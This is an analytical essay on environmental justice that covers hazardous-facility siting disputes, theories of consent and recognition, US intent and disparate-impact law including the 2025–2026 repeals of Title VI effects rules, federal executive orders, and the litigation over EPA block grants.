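Hunold and Young (1998), in *Justice, Democracy, and Hazardous Siting*, argue that it would be wrong for an official to apply any of these standards without involving citizens. They hold that it is unjust, other things being equal, to impose a risk on citizens who had no part in the siting process. That objection would apply even if the official divided the risk perfectly. They also expect inclusive discussion to produce the fairest outcomes, but whether it does depends on what happens in real disputes.

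Chemical Waste Management wanted to burn 222 million pounds of hazardous waste a year in an incinerator at its existing site, four miles from Kettleman City, California, a town of about 1,500 people. California requires an environmental review so that the public knows what a project will do, but this review was in English. The residents' lawyer, Ralph Abascal, writes in *California Rural Legal Assistance and Environmental Justice* that they asked repeatedly for a Spanish translation and met resistance. The county supervisors approved the incinerator by three votes to one, and an unusual alliance of opponents sued. The Los Angeles Times reported in February 1991 that farm workers who spoke little English had joined with a grower who had 2,700 acres of crops to protect.

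On 30 December 1991 a state judge set the permit aside in *El Pueblo Para el Aire y Agua Limpio v. County of Kings* (Gunther, 1991). He found that the lack of translation had "effectively precluded" residents' meaningful involvement. He wrote that state law "would have justified" translating a long summary of the review, meeting notices and hearing testimony, but he did not say the law required it, and most of the ruling concerns errors in the review itself. He also rejected two of the residents' arguments. He thought the review was readable enough, although their lawyers had calculated that a reader needed four years of college to understand it, and he found no proof that the prospect of tax revenue had biased the supervisors. The county appealed, though not on translation. The company then withdrew its application, and the appeal ended by September 1993 without a higher court ruling.

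The review contained serious errors. It treated the incinerator's soot and smog-forming gases as insignificant, partly because the company would buy emission offsets from a refinery in Hanford. Offsets are credits for pollution that someone else has stopped releasing. Gunther pointed out that these would let the incinerator emit about half of what the refinery used to, and would not remove any of the incinerator's own emissions. The calculated total for the whole air basin fell, but Kettleman City would get a new source of pollution. Elsewhere in the review, a consultant had judged the lead harmless to grazing land using an emission rate of 0.221 pounds an hour, when the review's own figure was 0.44.

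Information gives residents a chance to catch such mistakes, and a voice lets them tell officials things the officials don't know. A local group had sent in data on other sources of pollution, but the county did not seriously consider it. This gives only modest support to the claim that participation improves decisions, because it took a lawsuit to expose the errors, and a translation would have repeated them in a second language.

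Both can also exist without changing the result. Agencies now publish in Spanish about Kettleman City. EPA (2019) issued a draft analysis that listed poor air quality, arsenic in the drinking water above the legal limit, and nearby truck routes, and the state's hazardous waste regulator, DTSC (2024), released a document on the waste site. In 2014, between the incinerator case and these documents, the state allowed the landfill there to expand over local objections.

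Shrader-Frechette therefore wants people near a proposed hazard to have not only a voice but also the rights of a medical patient, including the right to refuse. Their consent counts only if they have all the relevant information, can understand it, are competent to decide, and are free of coercion. McShane describes how Shrader-Frechette applies these conditions to a uranium enrichment plant proposed for rural Louisiana. During site selection, the criteria and the alternatives were withheld, and the communities most likely to be affected were left out. Shrader-Frechette also considered the residents' economic need severe enough to amount to coercion.

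That last condition is hard to accept as it stands. If need invalidates consent, a very poor town can never agree to a facility, however well it understands the terms and however much it wants the money. It seems better to say that poverty gives outsiders a reason to improve the town's other options and to be suspicious of a deal that pays it little. People who do not exist yet cannot consent at all, a problem Shrader-Frechette raises about the nuclear waste planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

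Another weakness of the comparison with medicine is that a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, while a town that refuses a landfill may send it to another town. The contaminated soil ended up in Warren County partly because Chatham County refused to sell its land. When only some places can refuse, the power to refuse makes the distribution worse. If every place could refuse, there might be nowhere to put the waste, and officials would have to ask whether anyone should be producing it.

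### Is disrespect a separate wrong?

The political theorist Iris Marion Young, writing before her article with Hunold, argued that theories of distribution ignore why some groups keep getting less. She attributed the pattern partly to disrespect. When a society treats a group as inferior, the insult harms its members directly, and they also drop out of political life, leaving other people to decide where the burdens go. Nancy Fraser reached a similar view but put less weight on psychology. Her test is status, meaning whether institutions let members of a group take part as full members of society. The county would fail that test if it ran its hearings as though only English speakers mattered, even if the people of Kettleman City could not prove that any official despised them.

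Critics reply that this adds nothing. As Schlosberg reports the objection, Rawls already assumed equal respect for all citizens, and David Miller considers respect a precondition of fair distribution and a part of fair procedure. On this view, a town that has its fair share of the risk and a fair hearing has nothing more to demand.

Schlosberg gives three answers. First, he makes the practical argument that a fair distribution will never come about without social respect, so a theory that takes respect for granted is of little use to people who don't have it. Second, he says his opponents are inconsistent, because a theory can't both assume respect and distribute it. Third, he follows Young in saying that respect is a relationship between people, so a state can extend the vote but can't hand out respect as it does housing assistance.

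The practical answer shows that disrespect causes unfair distributions, but not that it is a separate injustice. Low voter turnout also seems to attract waste facilities, and nobody calls turnout a dimension of justice. The charge of inconsistency applies only to theorists who say both things, and Miller can reply that justice presupposes respect. Young's point about relationships is harder to answer. Abascal told an audience in 1993 that stigma troubled people more than the health risk did, and that it was "disrespectful" to place hazards where residents lacked political power. If the company had picked Kettleman City because it expected farm workers to keep quiet, the residents would have a grievance even if the incinerator had been harmless and every notice had come in good Spanish.

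A critic could call that grievance procedural, since the company chose the site before any hearing. Whether recognition is a separate category may then be partly a matter of labeling. Keeping it separate is still useful, because an agency that only measures exposure and counts public meetings would miss what angered Abascal's clients.

### Sharing hazards or producing less

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed amount of waste, an assumption many activists reject. In the United Church of Christ's *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991), delegates to the 1991 summit demanded an end to the production of toxins and of all hazardous waste and radioactive materials. They also called for universal protection from poisons that threaten clean air, land, water and food, and asked individuals to produce as little waste as possible. None of the seventeen principles calls for an equal share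 of landfills. Abascal likewise said that equal distribution of dangerous facilities should not be the ultimate goal, and preferred alternatives such as recycling, which employ more people.

Source reduction means producing less of a hazard, rather than moving or spreading it. Suppose, in the example of the three towns, that the factories halve their waste without changing where it goes. The risk from the waste falls to 5 points in Ashby, 15 in Burton and 40 in Carlow. Carlow's total is then 140, the same as if the towns shared the original amount equally, and no town is exposed to more than before. For anyone who cares mainly about safety, this is plainly better than sharing. It also avoids the levelling-down objection. If the safety limit were 90 instead of 150, sharing could never meet it, because Carlow's risk is over 90 even without the waste.

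But Carlow would still bear two-thirds of what remained, for a tenth of the benefits. Source reduction resolves that complaint only if production stops altogether, and ending the production of all radioactive materials would mean giving up some cancer treatments. Nor does it help with waste that already exists. Congress had already acted against PCBs when North Carolina had to find a place for its contaminated soil. The Principles cover existing waste by making producers responsible for detoxifying it and containing it "at the point of production", but this is also a siting rule, and it favours people who live far from factories.

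Each aim therefore depends on the other, and sharing hazards may even lead to source reduction. Ashby's residents have little reason to complain about the factories while they carry 10 points of risk, but they would have much more reason if they carried 72. Wenz seems to have had this in mind. According to College of Charleston study questions on his essay, he proposed assigning communities points for the unwanted facilities they host and expected this to cut the production of hazards drastically. The scheme would work only if rich towns couldn't pay to send their share somewhere else.

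## Must unequal effects be intended to be unlawful?

Under US federal law, unequal effects now mostly have to be intended to be unlawful. People who want to challenge a landfill as racial discrimination have had two main routes, the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Equal Protection Clause forbids states and local governments to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that only intentional discrimination violates it. Title VI bars race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and it has the same limit. But for about sixty years federal agencies also had rules against disparate impact, meaning unequal effects of a neutral rule or decision on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them. At least nine agencies repealed those rules between December 2025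 and September 2026, and a federal judge struck down the EPA's.

### Proving a purpose

In Washington v. Davis (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not violate the Constitution and that the plaintiffs also had to prove a racial purpose.

A year later, in Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp., the Court explained how someone might prove one. A suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone land for a racially integrated housing development. The Court told judges to start with the effect of a decision, and accepted that in rare cases a pattern is so stark that only race can explain it. In all other cases they need further evidence, which can include:

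- the historical background, especially earlier official acts with a discriminatory purpose
- the events just before the decision, such as a sudden rezoning once officials learn who plans to move in
- departures from the normal procedure
- departures from the usual criteria, when the factors that officials normally care about pointed the other way
- minutes, reports and statements by the people who made the decision.

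Challengers need to show only that race was one of the motives, but the government still wins if it shows that it would have made the same decision without that motive. The developers in Arlington Heights lost because the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had handled their request in the ordinary way.

In 1979, in a case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Court added that officials must have acted "because of" the harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" it. This rules out many complaints about siting. A county that picks a poor town because nobody there has time to fight has taken advantage of the residents, but it had no racial purpose unless it used race to predict that they wouldn't fight. The clause also binds only governments. When a private company chooses the site, residents usually have to show that the office that issued the permit had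 a racial purpose.

Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management, the Houston case for which Robert Bullard mapped the city's dumps, showed how difficult it is to prove intent. The residents were challenging a permit from the Texas Department of Health, so Judge Gabrielle McDonald examined that department's record. Of the 17 sites with its permits, 10 were in census tracts where minorities made up a quarter or less of the population when the site opened, and 14 were in tracts where they made up half or less. In December 1979 she refused to block the landfill. She wrote that she might well have denied the permit herself, because it made no sense to put a waste site so close to a high school that had no air conditioning.

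Her figures look very different from Bullard's partly because they cover different decisions. He found eleven of the city's thirteen landfills and incinerators in mostly Black neighbourhoods, but his count went back to the 1920s and included places the state department had not approved. The court's figures also describe only the tract containing each site, so they leave out people living just across a boundary.

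The residents in R.I.S.E. v. Kay (1991) had stronger statistical evidence but still lost. King and Queen County, Virginia, was about half Black. Since 1969 it had opened three landfills in areas that were almost entirely Black, and it was planning another where 39 of the 61 people within half a mile were Black. It had also opposed a private landfill in a mostly white area. The judge agreed that the county's landfills had disproportionately affected Black residents, but he held that the Constitution does not require officials to equalise the effects of their decisions. The county had environmental reasons for opposing the private landfill, and tests had found the new site suitable.

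If each of the county's four sites had an even chance of being in a mostly Black area, the chance of all four being in one would be about one in sixteen. That is suspicious but could be luck. A single county or permit office sites so few facilities that its record alone will rarely prove much. The national surveys cover enough facilities, hundreds of them, to easily rule out luck, but they combine the choices of many companies and officials, so no single defendant is responsible for the total.

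In Inclusive Louisiana v. St. James Parish, filed in 2023, two community groups and a church accuse a parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) of steering heavy industry towards Black residents for decades. They say that 20 of the 24 plants the parish allowed over 46 years went to two majority-Black districts, and that its 2014 land-use plan gave white areas protections that Black areas did not get. The trial judge dismissed the main discrimination claims as too late, counting from the plan's adoption. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, revived the suit because the residents had alleged a pattern that continued after 2014. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. If they are, the residents will still have to rule out other explanations, such as access to the river and the advantages of building near existing plants.

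### Rules that only the government could enforce

Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in any programme that receives federal money, and it tells agencies to write rules to "effectuate" that ban. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare wrote the first set in December 1964, and other agencies copied it. These rules barred recipients of federal money from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect. The Justice Department's version later also barred them from choosing a facility's location with the "purpose or effect" of discriminating, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact*. State environmental agencies take EPA money, so the EPA's version applied to the permits they issued, even for private plants.

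An unequal effect did not automatically break the rules. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a complainant generally has to use statistics to show that a particular policy caused significant harm to a protected group and, if the policy has a legitimate goal, to show a less discriminatory way of reaching it.

The Warren County landfill shows how this test differs from the constitutional one. North Carolina had ended up with two essentially equal sites, so opponents could have proposed the Chatham County site as the less discriminatory alternative. The state would have replied that Chatham County refused to sell. They would then have argued over whether the state could have got the land by offering more money or changing the law, and nobody would have had to prove what officials thought about Black people.

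In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue over intentional discrimination under Title VI but cannot sue to enforce the effects rules. Martha Sandoval had sued under the Justice Department's effects rule because Alabama gave its driving test only in English. The Court ruled against her by five votes to four, reasoning that the effects rules forbid conduct that the statute itself permits. It assumed, without deciding, that the rules were valid. After the ruling, only federal agencies could enforce them, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026).

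Five days before that decision, residents of Waterfront South, a mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhood in Camden, New Jersey, won an injunction against a plant that would grind slag for cement. In South Camden Citizens in Action v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection, Judge Stephen Orlofsky found that the state had checked only whether the plant's dust would meet federal air standards. It had not considered the neighbourhood's existing pollution and poor health, or the roughly 77,000 truck trips a year that the plant would bring.

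After Sandoval, Orlofsky kept the injunction in force by relying on Section 1983, an older civil rights law that lets people sue state officials for violating their federal rights. The Third Circuit reversed him in December 2001, reasoning that an agency's rule cannot create a right enforceable under Section 1983 if the statute behind the rule does not contain that right.

Residents could now only complain to the EPA. The US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 2016 that the agency had never made a formal finding of discrimination. The effects rules therefore protected people much less than their wording suggests, and repealing them removed less protection than it would have if the EPA had enforced them.

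### Louisiana v. EPA and the repeals

The EPA started using the rules more seriously under President Biden. It investigated how Louisiana issued air permits along the industrial stretch of the Mississippi known as "Cancer Alley" and found that Black residents there faced high health risks. *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the agency closed the investigation after a backlash from Republican officials. Louisiana had already sued over the rules themselves, and it continued the case.

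On 23 January 2024 Judge James Cain temporarily barred the EPA and the Justice Department from enforcing the effects rules against Louisiana. According to an EPA case summary (2025), he reasoned that Congress must state conditions on federal money unambiguously, and that Title VI does not mention unintended effects. He also applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great importance. He held that the 1983 Supreme Court decision the agencies cited in support of such rules did not settle the matter, because the Court had not applied the requirement of clarity. He also objected to the EPA's requests that Louisiana study the combined effect of many polluters. The EPA called these requests guidance, but he thought it was imposing them as conditions for grants and permits.

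The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Judgment* (2024) made the injunction permanent seven months later, on 22 August 2024. The permanent injunction protects "any entity" in Louisiana, including private companies and local governments, whereas the earlier order covered only the state and its agencies. In the accompanying *Memorandum Ruling* (2024), Cain wrote that the rules were illegal anywhere in the country, but that Louisiana had asked for an injunction only within its own borders.

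Louisiana asked for broader relief a month later. The Fifth Circuit had just ruled, in a case about tipped workers' pay, that courts must throw out a regulation with a fundamental defect that the agency cannot fix. The EPA and the Justice Department opposed Louisiana's request in October 2024. Cain granted it on 15 September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Louisiana District Court Vacates Nationwide Environmental Justice Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). His order set aside both agencies' rules nationwide to the extent that they created liability for disparate impact.

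By then the government no longer wanted the rules. In Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, President Trump had called for an end to disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its effects rules on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect and without taking public comments. It deleted the words "or effect" from the clause on choosing sites.

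Other agencies followed with nearly identical rules. The Commerce Department's took effect on 16 April 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), and the Department of Transportation followed on 11 June. The Labor Department's rule took effect on 2 July and also removed "effect" from the provisions on site selection, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The Education Department and the Department of Health and Human Services repealed their earlier provisions in late July, and the Small Business Administration did so on 29 September. The Interior and Agriculture departments have also repealed theirs. The EPA sent its repeal to the White House for review on 11 August, but it was still unpublished on 28 August, according to the National Law Review (2026).

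While it stands, Cain's order makes the EPA's repeal largely redundant. The order may matter more under a future president, whose administration could issue a new effects rule, but Louisiana could then raise the same objections in the same court. The government had 60 days to appeal, though both defendants now want the outcome Louisiana sought. Cain's reasoning does not bind judges elsewhere, and the Supreme Court still hasn't decided whether Title VI permits effects rules.

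Residents can still use statistics as evidence of intent. The Small Business Administration's repeal explicitly preserves this use of outcome data, according to National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove* (2026). Residents' legal position is therefore roughly what it was after Arlington Heights in 1977. The repeals also do not change state laws, some of which set their own permit conditions in heavily polluted places.

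### Is an intent test the right one?

The legal case for requiring intent starts with the text of Title VI, since discriminating "on the ground of race" most naturally means treating people differently because of their race. The Justice Department argues that a rule cannot "effectuate" a ban by forbidding what the ban allows, and that Congress has never amended Title VI to cover unintended effects. But Congress also left the effects rules in place for sixty years, even when it amended Title VI in 1988, so its silence supports neither side much. The Justice Department also cites Loper Bright, in which the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. However, that decision still allows judges to give weight to a reading that an agency adopted around the time of enactment and has kept since, and the first effects rules date from the same year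 as the Act. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the effects rules were valid, but its reasoning in Sandoval favours the Justice Department.

A second argument is that an effects test pushes officials to think about race. Florida's attorney general, Ashley Moody, led a petition that compared the EPA's approach to "racial engineering", Grist reported. Suppose an official has two equally good sites for a landfill, one in a mostly Black town and one in a mostly white town, and picks the white town only to keep the numbers even. The white residents would have a fair complaint that they got the landfill because of their race. However, many less discriminatory alternatives do not move a hazard onto anyone else. In Camden, the state could have considered limits on diesel trucks, which would have helped every resident. Officials can also compare the total pollution in each town without looking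 at race.

The Justice Department also complains that a recipient may not know about an unequal effect unless it pays for an investigation. This is a real cost, but an intent test gives recipients a reason not to investigate. An office that never checks who lives near the plants it permits leaves no record of having known about the effect, so it is harder to sue.

Defenders of an effects test reply that motives are easy to hide. In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026), Catherine Lhamon, who ran civil rights enforcement at the Education Department under Presidents Obama and Biden, says of schools that intentional discrimination is harder to prove. The problem is probably worse in siting, where decision-makers can nearly always cite soil, roads or land prices as a respectable reason for their choice.

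An official may also have no discriminatory motive, as when approving a factory in a neighbourhood that a city zoned for industry in the 1940s because Black people lived there. An intent test covers the zoning decision, whose makers are probably dead, but not the approval, which adds the pollution. An effects test can cover the approval, but it is harder to apply when residents arrived after the plant, because the permit office can say that the housing market caused the disparity.

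Much of the moral disagreement is about responsibility. It seems unfair to call an official a discriminator for a result she neither wanted nor foresaw. That is a good reason to require intent before punishing or condemning someone, but a weaker reason to leave a harmful practice in place. The usual remedy under the effects rules was to change the practice, with the loss of federal money as a last resort. People also have duties concerning harm they do not intend. A company that carelessly poisons a well, for example, has to pay for it. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers, who presumably do not intend a catastrophe.

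The remaining argument for an effects test is that residents breathe the same air whatever the official intended. This is true, but it supports broader protection than the Title VI rules ever offered. People in a poor white town beside the same plants are harmed too, and they would have had no claim under an intent test or an effects test because the rules covered only race, colour and national origin.

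## What did US federal policy do, and what is left of it?

From 1994 to 2025, federal policy on environmental justice consisted mostly of presidents' instructions to their own agencies. President Trump revoked those instructions in January 2025, in his first two days back in office. The main remaining dispute is over roughly $2.8 billion in grants, because Congress had ordered the EPA to award them.

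### The 1994 order

Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12898 on 11 February 1994, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Actions To Address Environmental Justice in Minority Populations and Low-Income Populations* (1994). He told each agency to make environmental justice "part of its mission" by identifying and addressing the "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of its work on minority and low-income populations. Agencies had a year to write a strategy and two years to report on progress. Where practicable, they also had to study people's combined exposure to several hazards and collect data on who lived around certain facilities. Much of this was left to the agencies' discretion. For example, the order said they "may" translate crucial documents, so it would not have guaranteed the people of Kettleman City a Spanish version of a federal review.

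President Clinton left the meaning of "disproportionately high and adverse" to a working group of agency heads. In 1997 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw federal environmental reviews, issued guidance. Agencies assessing health effects were to consider whether the harm was significant or above accepted norms, whether the group's risk "appreciably" exceeded that of the general population or another comparison group, and whether the group already faced other hazards. Suppose a new highway gave people in a mostly Black neighbourhood a cancer risk of three in a billion, and everyone else one in a billion. The effect would be disproportionate but far too small to count as high. If the highway gave everybody a risk of one in a thousand, the effect would be high but not disproportionate. The guidance set no number for "appreciably", and an agency that found a disproportionately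 high and adverse effect could still approve the project.

Nobody could sue an agency for ignoring the order. Clinton wrote that it was intended only to improve the "internal management of the executive branch" and created no right that anyone could enforce in court. Presidents routinely include such a clause in executive orders, which are instructions to people who work for the president. Giving outsiders a right to sue the government usually takes an act of Congress.

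Residents could partly get around this by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging agency decisions. If an agency included environmental justice in a review, a judge could check whether that analysis was reasonable. In *Vecinos para el Bienestar de la Comunidad Costera v. FERC* (2021), a federal appeals court in Washington faulted the energy regulator's review of two gas export terminals in Texas because it covered only people living within two miles, although the regulator had found that air pollution could spread much farther. The court told the regulator to reconsider but left the approvals in place.

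### Forty percent of what?

In Executive Order 14008, of 27 January 2021, President Biden added a goal, known as Justice40, that 40 percent of the "overall benefits" of certain federal investments should reach disadvantaged communities. It covered areas such as clean energy, transit, housing, water and the clean-up of old pollution. Officials used a mapping tool to identify these communities, which held about a third of the population. Meeting the goal would therefore have given their residents about a third more benefit per person than people elsewhere.

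The White House budget office left agencies to work out the benefits of each programme and how to measure them. For example, an agency might spend $10 million on a solar farm in a poor rural district. The farm would sell power across the region and let a gas plant in a city run less often.

| What the agency counts | Total | Share reaching disadvantaged communities |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by where the agency spends it | $10 million | 100% |
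| Construction jobs | 50 | 30% |
| Savings on electricity bills | $1 million a year | 10% |
| People breathing cleaner air | 20,000 | 60% |

There is good reason to count benefits rather than money, because this project would fully meet a spending target even though most of the jobs and nearly all of the savings go to other people. However, an agency that chooses its own measure can pick one it will meet. This project exceeds 40 percent if the agency measures cleaner air, but not if it measures jobs or savings on bills. There is also no obvious way to combine jobs and cleaner air into one total across hundreds of programmes, so it would have been hard to tell whether the government as a whole had met the goal.

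In April 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14096, which told agencies to consider cumulative burdens and extended their attention to disabled people and tribal members. It also changed the wording in Clinton's order from "disproportionately high and adverse" effects to "disproportionate and adverse" effects, a change the White House called a clarification. Like Clinton's order, it gave nobody a right to sue.

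Congress had meanwhile gone further in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which created the Environmental and Climate Justice Block Grants. It provided $2.8 billion for grants and $200 million for technical help, so reports give the total as either $2.8 billion or $3 billion. Under the law, the EPA's administrator "shall use" the money for grants that benefit disadvantaged communities, and the money was made available until 30 September 2026. Mother Jones' *Judge says EPA illegally cancelled a $2.8 billion environmental justice program* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit CleanAIRE NC for air sensors in four communities around Charlotte, North Carolina. Another grant, of $20 million, was for Jackson, Mississippi, where tap water was often brown and sometimes did not run. According to Mother Jones' *Trump ordered to release billions in resilience grants for disadvantaged communities*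 (2026), it would have paid for a centre with its own well, backup power and overnight shelter for up to 150 people.

### Did any of this reduce exposure?

There is little evidence that the orders themselves reduced disparities. Ten years after Clinton's order, the EPA's own inspector general concluded in *EPA Needs to Consistently Implement the Intent of the Executive Order on Environmental Justice* (2004) that the agency had neither identified the populations the order covered nor set criteria for deciding when they were disproportionately affected. These omissions made it hard for the agency to reduce any disparity.

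The gap in exposure to fine particles between Black and white Americans did narrow after 2000. *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* (Currie, Voorheis and Walker, 2023) linked census records to satellite-based estimates of pollution and attributed over 60 percent of the narrowing to the Clean Air Act, whose limits forced the largest reductions in places where more Black people lived. Those limits set a minimum of safety, as in the earlier example of three towns, and apply whatever the race of the people nearby. They also reduced inequality because the dirtiest places had to make the largest cuts. Clinton's order may have influenced how officials enforced the Act, but the study does not test that.

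It is too early to judge the block grants, and many of them will never produce results. The EPA ended the Jackson grant, for example, before any money arrived. CleanAIRE NC hoped that residents would use data from the air sensors to argue for less pollution, so the sensors could have helped clean the air only indirectly. Mother Jones cites an Associated Press estimate that the EPA rules and programmes the administration was cutting would have prevented roughly 30,000 deaths a year. That estimate covers far more than environmental justice policy, so it doesn't measure what the orders or grants were achieving.

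### January 2025

Trump undid the orders with four of his own.

| Trump's order | Date | What he did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14148 | 20 January 2025 | Revoked Biden's Orders 14008 and 14096, ending Justice40 |
| 14151 | 20 January 2025 | Told agencies to close environmental justice offices and end "equity-related" grants, as far as the law allowed |
| 14154 | 20 January 2025 | Paused spending under the Inflation Reduction Act; also revoked Order 14008 |
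| 14173 | 21 January 2025 | Revoked Clinton's Order 12898 |

The Council on Environmental Quality then told agencies to leave environmental justice out of their environmental reviews unless another law required it. In March 2025 Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, announced that he was closing the agency's environmental justice offices in Washington and all ten regions. The EPA had had an environmental justice office since 1992, and in 2022 Biden's officials went to Warren County to announce the office's expansion. The EPA has also proposed to stop speeding up residents' public records requests made for environmental justice reasons, according to National Law Review.

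One reason the administration has given is that environmental justice is a form of racial preference, and Trump revoked Clinton's order in a directive against "illegal discrimination". This objection has some force against policies that give benefits by race. But Clinton's order told agencies to examine effects on minority populations, not to favour them, and it also covered poor people of every race. Congress wrote the block grants for "disadvantaged communities" and left the EPA to define the term.

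According to National Law Review, the White House's 2027 budget proposal says the EPA's programme "enabled a witch hunt against private industry". Companies along Louisiana's industrial corridor had reason to dislike the EPA's investigation there. But an order that nobody could enforce in court could put little pressure on industry, and the EPA went decades without formally finding discrimination.

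Zeldin also argued that environmental justice funds went to activists instead of paying for clean-ups. That complaint is fairer about air sensors than about a well in Jackson. Zealan Hoover, who oversaw implementation at the EPA under Biden, told reporters after a June 2026 court ruling on the grants that communities had worked on these projects for years, and that the projects would have addressed long-standing pollution or climate risk. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants* (2026) reports Zeldin's warnings about fraud and waste, but those concerned a separate $20 billion clean-energy fund. Evidence of fraud would justify cancelling the suspect grants in either programme, but the EPA official who ended the block grants told a court that he had done so for "policy reasons".

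### The fight over the grants

That official, Travis Voyles, ended the whole block grant programme on 25 February 2025. The EPA later laid off the staff who ran it. In July 2025 Congress rescinded the programme's "unobligated" money, meaning any money the government had not yet legally committed. The litigation is about which court can hear the grantees' claims, whether the EPA broke the law, and whether any money remains.

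The Sustainability Institute, a South Carolina nonprofit, sued with other organisations and several cities over 38 grants from various federal programmes. Judge Richard Gergel ordered the government to restore 32 of them. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for South Carolina and four other states, unanimously overturned his order. Rushing (2026), in *The Sustainability Institute v. Trump*, explained that the plaintiffs were in substance asking the government to pay money promised in grant agreements. Such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money, so a grantee who wins there may be paid without the programme reopening.

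The plaintiffs then stopped asking Gergel to restore their own grants and instead challenged the decision to end the programme. This followed Justice Amy Coney Barrett's reasoning in a Supreme Court case about cancelled research grants that an ordinary federal court can strike down an agency's general policy, even if claims for payment have to go elsewhere. On 11 June 2026 Gergel ruled for the plaintiffs in *The Sustainability Institute v. Trump* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina. He wrote that Congress had said the EPA "shall use" the money for grants, and that an agency can't ignore a law because it disagrees with the policy. The government had argued that Congress's rescission left nothing to decide, and had not argued that ending the programme was legal. Gergel held that the rescission covered only uncommitted money.

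He nevertheless refused to order the EPA to restart the programme. That would presumably have meant making it rehire staff, which he called "impractical". He also declined to extend the September deadline. The EPA had broken the law and then dismissed the staff who could have corrected the violation, which made a remedy harder to order.

The EPA took the ruling to require very little, and said in an email of 24 June that it would "not make new grants" and would keep terminating the old ones (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). On 22 July Gergel ordered it to administer the programme until the end of September (Mother Jones, *EPA ordered—again—to release $2.8 billion in climate justice funds*, 2026). The EPA appealed on 3 August, saying that it had neither the money nor the staff to comply (Borst, *EPA appeals court order reviving $3B in climate justice grants*, 2026). Gergel wrote in August that the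 agency had not shown how restoring $1.6 billion in grants would harm it (News From The States). On 20 August the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to suspend his July order, and the programme will stay on hold until the appeal ends (Clark, *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause*, 2026).

A parallel case in Washington is also unresolved. A district judge dismissed it in August 2025, but a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the dismissal aside on 21 July 2026 in *Appalachian Voices v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The panel said the lower court should first have decided whether the rescission had made the case moot. It did not rule on whether the EPA had acted lawfully.

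*Cities, Groups Ask Judge To Keep $3B EPA Grant Funding Alive* (Briseño, 2026) reports that on 2 September, as the deadline approached, the plaintiffs in South Carolina asked Gergel to preserve the money during the appeal. *Underserved Communities Again Ask Courts to Restore Justice Grant Funding* (Green, 2026) describes another lawsuit that month. The deadline passed on 30 September, but this may not end the dispute. After such a deadline, an agency normally can't make new grants but has several more years to pay what it owes on old ones. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether a grant that the EPA cancelled unlawfully still counts as money it owes.

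Challengers have done better in some related cases. In June 2025 a Maryland judge restored three groups' "Thriving Communities" grants because Congress had "expressly required" spending on environmental justice, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Awards Reinstated for Environmental Justice Grant Program* (2025), though the EPA appealed. In August 2026 six of the ten D.C. Circuit judges hearing the case over the $20 billion clean-energy fund concluded that the EPA had probably broken the law by cancelling those grants "based solely on a policy disagreement" (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The following month a Trump-appointed judge ruled that the EPA had unlawfully ended a $7 billion solar programme, according to Mother Jones' *Trump-appointed judge smacks down EPA's termination of clean energy grants* (2026).

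These judges' reasoning could not have saved Justice40, because Congress had never required it. A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. Clinton's order lasted almost 31 years, through George W. Bush's presidency and Trump's first term, but perhaps only because it was so easy to ignore. Biden's two orders asked more of agencies, and one lasted just under four years and the other 21 months. People can enforce a statute, but the block grants show that this may not be enough when the money expires and the agency can dismiss the staff. Permanent duties are harder to avoid by delay. New Jersey wrote environmental justice into its permitting law in 2020, and state officials must still apply that law regardless of the president's views.

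## How is a community's total burden measured?

New Jersey's permitting law works only if officials can tell how much pollution a neighbourhood already has, and ordinary permitting doesn't require them to find out. When a company applies to build a plant, the regulator checks that plant's emissions against the limits for plants of its kind, without adding the emissions of nearby factories, which have their own permits.

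Suppose a state approves any plant that adds no more than 10 in a million to its neighbours' lifetime cancer risk, and twelve plants around one neighbourhood each add 8. All twelve are lawful, but together they add 96 in a million, almost ten times what the state would accept from one plant. Limits on pollution in outdoor air, such as the federal limit on fine particles, cover all sources together, but each limit applies to only one pollutant. WVTF radio's *Virginia boosting guidelines for environmental justice when permitting projects* (2026) quotes Kim Sudderth, an advocate who lives between shipyards in the historically Black Berkley neighbourhood of Norfolk, Virginia, on the result of judging plants separately: "one polluting facility plus one polluting facility plus another equals one polluting facility."

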